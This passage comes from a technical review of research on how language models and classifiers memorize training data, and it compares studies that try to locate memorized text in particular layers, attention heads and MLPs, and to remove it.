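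The model has too few coefficients to memorize everything. Ninety barcode features fit only about 9% of the noise left after fitting the useful features, and 495 fit about half. The networks in the experiments, by contrast, reached 100% training accuracy. The formula therefore shows how partial memorization can harm predictions, but it doesn't describe a network that has fitted every wrong label.

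### When flat directions are useful

In the barcode model, the curvature along a feature depends on the feature's variance, which is *μ<sub>i</sub>*² for a useful feature and 1 for a barcode feature. A useful feature with a large variance therefore has a sharp direction that is easy to keep. With a limited number of examples, however, some barcode directions look sharper than they really are. A useful feature has a distinct direction in the data only if

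$$\mu_i^2>1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

With 1,000 examples and 9 useful features, the threshold is about 1.30 for 90 barcode features and 1.71 for 495. A useful feature with a variance of 1.5 is above the threshold with 90 barcode features but below it with 495. Its direction then mixes with the barcode directions, so discarding flat directions also discards part of the useful feature.

Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on the amount of label noise. The model predicts best with all its directions when few labels are wrong, but with an intermediate number when many are wrong, because removing the noise then helps more than losing some useful information hurts.

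Flat directions matter for learning in real networks too. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), restricting training to the few sharpest directions stopped the training loss from falling. Training that excluded those directions proceeded almost normally, and when it remained stable, test accuracy was often as good as with ordinary training. *BSFA* (2025) likewise found that the size of the steps in the flatter directions largely determined how fast training progressed. These results show that networks can learn to generalize without moving along their sharpest directions. They don't show where memorized examples are stored, because nearly every direction counts as flat in these studies.

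Developers can also use flat directions to add knowledge to a language model without disturbing its existing knowledge. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) restricted weight changes to directions that were flat on a reference dataset. The edits succeeded at a high rate, and general abilities declined by less than 1% on average.

Training can add general skills in the same way. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (*CurvDelta*, 2026) measured curvature on 256 samples of general text, then trained language models in mathematics or programming, changing the weights only along flat directions. The models performed about as well on the new tasks as models trained by competing methods, and kept more of their general knowledge.

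Flatness depends on the data used to measure it. A direction that matters only for mathematics will look flat on text with little mathematics, whether it holds memorized sums or a general method. To test whether this explains the damage to arithmetic in Merullo and colleagues' edit, researchers could repeat the edit with curvature measured on text rich in arithmetic. If the edited model could still solve new sums but lost its memorized passages, the earlier damage probably came from the choice of data, not from removing memorized sums.

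## Where do language models store text they have memorized?

A language model can store whole paragraphs, rather than the one label per example that an image classifier stores. *Verbatim memorization* means a model can reproduce a long stretch of its training text exactly. To test for it, researchers give the model the start of a training passage (the prefix) and have it continue by always adding the most probable token. The passage counts as memorized if the continuation matches the original exactly. The prefix and the continuation are often 32 tokens each.

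This test is strict. A model that gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass it for only about 52% of passages. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized by Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. The models failed on 10% to 20% of the passages, although only a small share of the tokens differed. Eichin and colleagues suspect that small numerical differences between computers caused the failures.

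Most memorized text follows the ordinary patterns of language, so a model can fill in part of it without having stored it. A wrong label, by contrast, contradicts the pattern in the other examples. A classifier also usually trains on each wrong label in every epoch, while a language model may train on a passage only once unless the training data contain copies.

Unlike Feldman's definition, the prefix test also doesn't account for what the model would have written without the passage in its training data. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined the rarest 6% of the passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters had apparently memorized. More than half followed a template, and the rest were mostly number sequences, repetitions or slight variants of other text. Either the count of a passage's occurrences had missed near-copies,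 or an earlier version of the model could already produce the passage before training on it. When Huang and colleagues inserted a new passage into training once, in a batch of 128 sequences, the model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it.

### Gradients and one attention head

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers. The model continued 442 of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data perfectly for 50 tokens. The paper compared these with 12,422 paragraphs where the model made a mistake within about ten tokens.

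The paper computes the gradient of the loss on the continuation for each component of the network and records its largest entry. For memorized paragraphs, relatively more of the gradient is in the lower layers. The paper is inconsistent about the absolute sizes. Memorized paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs do according to the abstract, but smaller ones according to a figure caption. The safest reading is that the gradient is distributed differently across the layers.

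Stoehr and colleagues then searched for weights that affect a memorized paragraph but not other text, much as Maini and colleagues had done for images. For ten steps, they trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed memorized paragraphs at least as well as training all the weights and damaged other continuations less, whereas training a random 0.1% did not work.

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. One head in the second layer had especially large gradients. It attended mostly to rare words, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency and the attention it received.

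Distinctive words in the prefix also had a large effect on the output. Replacing "email" in a newsletter notice, about 20 tokens before the continuation, shortened the matching text from 50 tokens to 5. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look it up. If so, the head helps retrieve paragraphs but need not store any of them.

### Planted and naturally memorized text

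*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) used two benchmarks to test five methods for finding the MLP neurons responsible for a memorized passage.

In the first, they planted the text themselves. They picked a small random set of MLP weights across all layers and trained only those until the model could recite a new sentence, such as a definition of the Gamma coronavirus variant. They did this for 156 sentences, each with its own set of weights and a fresh copy of the model. A method's score was its recall, the share it found of the neurons whose weights had been trained.

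The second benchmark used passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, so nobody knows which neurons store them. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method had selected for one passage. If the method chose the right neurons, the model should forget that passage and keep the others.

Both benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, although one measures whether a method finds the weights that changed and the other measures whether it finds neurons the model needs. The best method came from research on pruning. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the target passage's tokens. However, all five methods selected neurons that the model also needed to reproduce other memorized passages.

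The planted sentences are probably easier to find than naturally memorized text, because Chang and colleagues confined each one to a few neurons, while ordinary training can change every weight.

### Comparing a model with its twin

Huang and colleagues trained pairs of Pythia models from the same checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training). Both models in a pair continued on the same data, but one also trained on new passages at regular intervals. The other shows what the model would have been like without those passages.

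In one experiment, researchers replaced the activations for one prefix token in one layer with activations from unrelated text. Some tokens in the memorized continuation did not depend on the prefix. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. When the text had no clear structure, its tokens depended more on rare words in the prefix.

They also transferred activations from the model that had memorized the passages to its twin. To find out whether an MLP's own weights had to change, they computed

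$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

Each *p* is the share of cases in which the twin produces the next memorized token. For *p*<sub>out</sub>, the twin receives the output of the other model's MLP. For *p*<sub>in</sub>, it receives only the input to that MLP and computes the output with its own weights. For *p*<sub>none</sub>, it receives neither, only the surrounding activations. If *p*<sub>none</sub> is 10%, *p*<sub>in</sub> is 40% and *p*<sub>out</sub> is 50%, then *R* is 0.75, so the twin's own weights, which were never trained on the passage, achieve three quarters of the effect of receiving the other MLP's output.

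In models with 160 million parameters, *R* was above 50% for most MLP and attention layers. It was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, so these are the most likely places for stored information. Huang and colleagues left out of the calculation about a quarter of the memorized tokens, which the twin could predict anyway.

Transferring activations from the last layer gave the correct next token in 85% of cases, but almost no transfer produced four correct tokens in a row, and none produced a whole passage. The model seems to rebuild a passage token by token, using general knowledge of language where possible.

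This makes memorized text hard to remove. Huang and colleagues applied three removal methods to GPT-Neo 125M, then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. After one method, the original prompt recovered 19 tokens on average, while the best prompt that started or ended at a different point recovered 35. After neuron pruning, the averages were 4 and 14. Part of this gap is expected, because the best of many prompts will do somewhat better than a single one, and some of the altered prompts included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. Still, for the two methods based on fine-tuning, the share of passages that could be recovered in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the altered ones. As with image generators, stopping the usual prompt from retrieving an item had not erased it.

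### Location depends on the task

Dankers and Titov also compared models with twins, but studied wrong labels for texts instead of recited passages. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, early layers were especially important for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Later layers mattered more for sorting texts by topic. The tasks ranked similarly across four 12-layer models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85.

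To see why early layers mattered, Dankers and Titov drew a line in each layer between the centres of two classes and tracked where mislabelled texts fell along it. The texts moved gradually from their true class to the assigned one, starting in the first layers. Replacing early layers therefore interrupts the move near its start, whereas by the late layers the texts have already moved most of the way. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

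### Guessed and recalled text

Other evidence suggests that memorized text is stored in the highest layers. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, switched off attention in those layers, which reduced verbatim memorization while preserving the models' performance. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried to reconcile this with the evidence for lower layers by separating memorized text that a model can *guess*, because it mostly repeats the prefix or follows from it, as in a numbered list, from text that the model has to *recall*.

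Small convolutional networks were trained to sort passages into guessed, recalled and non-memorized using only attention weights from Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. These weights show how much each token draws on each earlier one. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was at least 89% for all three classes. With an older scheme that also divided memorized passages by their number of copies, the lowest score for any class was 64.7%.

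Guessed passages differed from the others mainly in the lower layers, where tokens in the continuation attended to matching tokens in the prefix. Recalled passages differed mainly in the top layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. Non-memorized text relied more on the middle layers. According to Dentan and colleagues, this is why switching off attention in the top layers can stop recitation with little other harm. They also found that 54% of the memorized paragraphs in Stoehr and colleagues' study were computer code. Code is often easy to guess, which they argue explains why the lower layers were important in that study.

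The result for guessed text partly follows from the definition, since repeated words produce this attention pattern whether or not the model has seen the passage before. The method also shows only where attention differs. Dentan and colleagues did not change the attention weights to test whether recitation depends on them, and they did not examine the MLPs.

### Following memorization through training

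Predictable text can't be the only reason lower layers stand out. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive passages and still attributed most of the learning to the lower layers.

They split each change in the loss on a passage into contributions from different parts of a training update. If *u* is one part, such as the part due to a single training example, its contribution is

$$I=-\Phi\cdot u=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

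Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged over the course of the update. A negative *I* means this part of the update lowered the loss. The effect is largest when the loss is sensitive to the weights, the update is large, and the gradient and the update point in similar directions. The dot product is a sum over all the weights, so it can also be split by layer.

Eichin and colleagues simulated updates at saved checkpoints of Pythia models, using 64 memorized passages and 64 others. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine between a passage's gradient and the update from that passage was typically 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data, about 0.25 for memorized passages with five copies or fewer, and about 0.18 for the others. These values are below 1 mainly because the optimizer rescales the step for each weight. For memorized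 passages, the lower layers contributed most to the cosine, and the MLPs contributed about twice as much as they did for the other passages.

For passages with many copies, updates from the rest of the training data partly opposed the updates from the passages themselves, especially in the four lowest layers. This suggests that these passages need many copies because other training keeps overwriting them. This opposition was largely absent for memorized passages with few copies.

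These simulated updates show where a model would learn a passage at each stage of training, which may not be where past updates stored it. The simulation also left out momentum, the part of each update carried over from earlier steps.

As a check, Eichin and colleagues zeroed the weights with the largest contributions, excluding the input embeddings. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing about 0.002% of the weights stopped all the recitation and raised the loss on other text only slightly. Most of the removed weights were in attention layers, even though the MLPs had contributed more to the learning.

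In the same model, removing a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 memorized passages intact, but it also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. Eichin and colleagues found no head with a comparable effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Because dozens of unrelated passages depend on the first-layer head, it is more likely to help retrieve them than to store them all.

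The strict test also makes it hard to distinguish forgetting from mild general damage. If removing a head lowered accuracy on each token from 99.5% to 95%, the share of 32-token continuations without an error would fall from 85% to 19%.

### Attention heads and noise

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families. They replaced one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and ranked the heads by how much this changed the memorized text.

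In Pythia 12B, the top 20% of heads for one kind of text overlapped with the top 20% for another by 15% on average (the heads in both groups divided by the heads in either). Two random groups of this size would overlap by about 11%. For passages of the same kind, the overlap was 68%. The few heads that mattered for many kinds of text were mostly in the early and middle layers, although OLMo-2 13B also had some in later layers. Chen and colleagues ranked the heads only on memorized text, so these shared heads may be important for producing any text.

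Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the output of the first layer. In later layers, the network's internal activity moved back toward that of the undisturbed model, but less so for memorized text than for other text. They take this as evidence that recitation relies on specific, sensitive components.

Stoehr and colleagues had found that memorized paragraphs were harder to disrupt on average, but they replaced only one token of the prefix at a time, leaving the other 49 intact. Noise disturbs every token at once. A model might therefore cope well with one replaced token but poorly with noise in all 50.

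### Recognizing memorized text

A model's activations may reveal that a passage is memorized without causing the model to produce it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish memorized passages, such as software licences, from close paraphrases, then tested it on a passage and paraphrase it had not seen. To allow for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a second probe that distinguished between two non-memorized paraphrases. The difference in accuracy, averaged over the layers, was 0.35 for Pythia 70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral 7B. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy was close to chance.

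An untrained network, which has memorized nothing, also produced a positive result. In a comparison using seven passages, the average difference was 0.19 for Pythia 70M with random weights and 0.32 for the trained model, so more than half of the trained model's average may have nothing to do with memorization. The later layers provide better evidence. The untrained model's difference peaked in the first of its six layers and disappeared by the last, while the trained model's reached 0.64 in the fourth.

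Rupa and Andy then removed the direction that the probe used in the fourth layer. The difference in that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the text, and the typical probability of a memorized token fell by at most about 11%. The model therefore does not need the direction that best identifies memorized text in order to recite it.

### Why the reported layers disagree

The studies differ in both the text they examined and the measurements they made:

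| Study | Memorized material | Measurement | Where it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | Paragraphs, over half of them code | Gradients after training | Lower layers |
| Huang and colleagues | New passages inserted into training | Activations transferred between twin models | Mainly lower layers |
| Dankers and Titov | Wrong labels for texts | Layers swapped or retrained | Early layers, but deeper for some tasks |
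| Menta and colleagues | Recited text | Attention switched off | Highest layers |
| Dentan and colleagues | Guessed and recalled passages | Differences in attention | Lower layers for guessed text, top layers for recalled text |
| Eichin and colleagues | Passages without code or repetition | Simulated training updates | Lower layers, especially MLPs |
| Chen and colleagues | Many kinds of text | Attention heads replaced | Early and middle layers, varying by model family |
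| Rupa and Andy | Mostly licences and standard web text | Probes | Varies with model size |

Several of these answers could be true of the same model. Suppose a passage begins with a rare surname. An attention head in layer 1 passes the surname on to later tokens, an MLP in layer 3 uses it to produce the next word, and attention in layer 12 makes that word fit the one before. The attention in layers 1 and 12 already worked this way on other text, so training on the passage changed only the MLP.

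Removing any of the three components would stop the recitation, so ablation could point to layer 1, 3 or 12. Gradients could be large in all three, since they all affect the output. A probe might detect the passage in any layer from 3 onwards. Only a comparison with a model that had not trained on the passage would single out layer 3.

Where a model stores memorized text can also depend on the kind of text. Code and other highly structured text made up 74% of the memorized sequences that Chen and colleagues found in Pythia 12B, but only 40% in OLMo-2 32B. A model may reproduce a repeated line of code mostly by copying from the prefix, but it may need information in its weights to reproduce a paragraph of prose.

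Comparisons between twins deserve the most weight in deciding where memorized text is stored, and they point mainly to the lower half of the network. However, they come from small models, and one of them concerns wrong labels. Merullo and colleagues stopped most recitation in OLMo-2 by editing three late layers, but suppressing text by editing a layer is weaker evidence that the layer stores it.

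### Choosing where the text goes

Developers could also decide during training where a model stores repeated text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) adapts example-tied dropout to language models. Each sequence has an identifier that activates the same memorization neurons every time the sequence appears in training. Developers can switch these neurons off after training. The paper reports that this isolated memorized text in a model with about a billion parameters without sacrificing its general language ability. With ordinary training, memorized text that sounded natural became entangled with that ability, which agrees with the findings of Huang and colleagues.

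Models trained this way could also provide a harder test for the methods that Chang and colleagues compared. The models would learn the text while learning language in general, and researchers would still know which neurons the methods should find.
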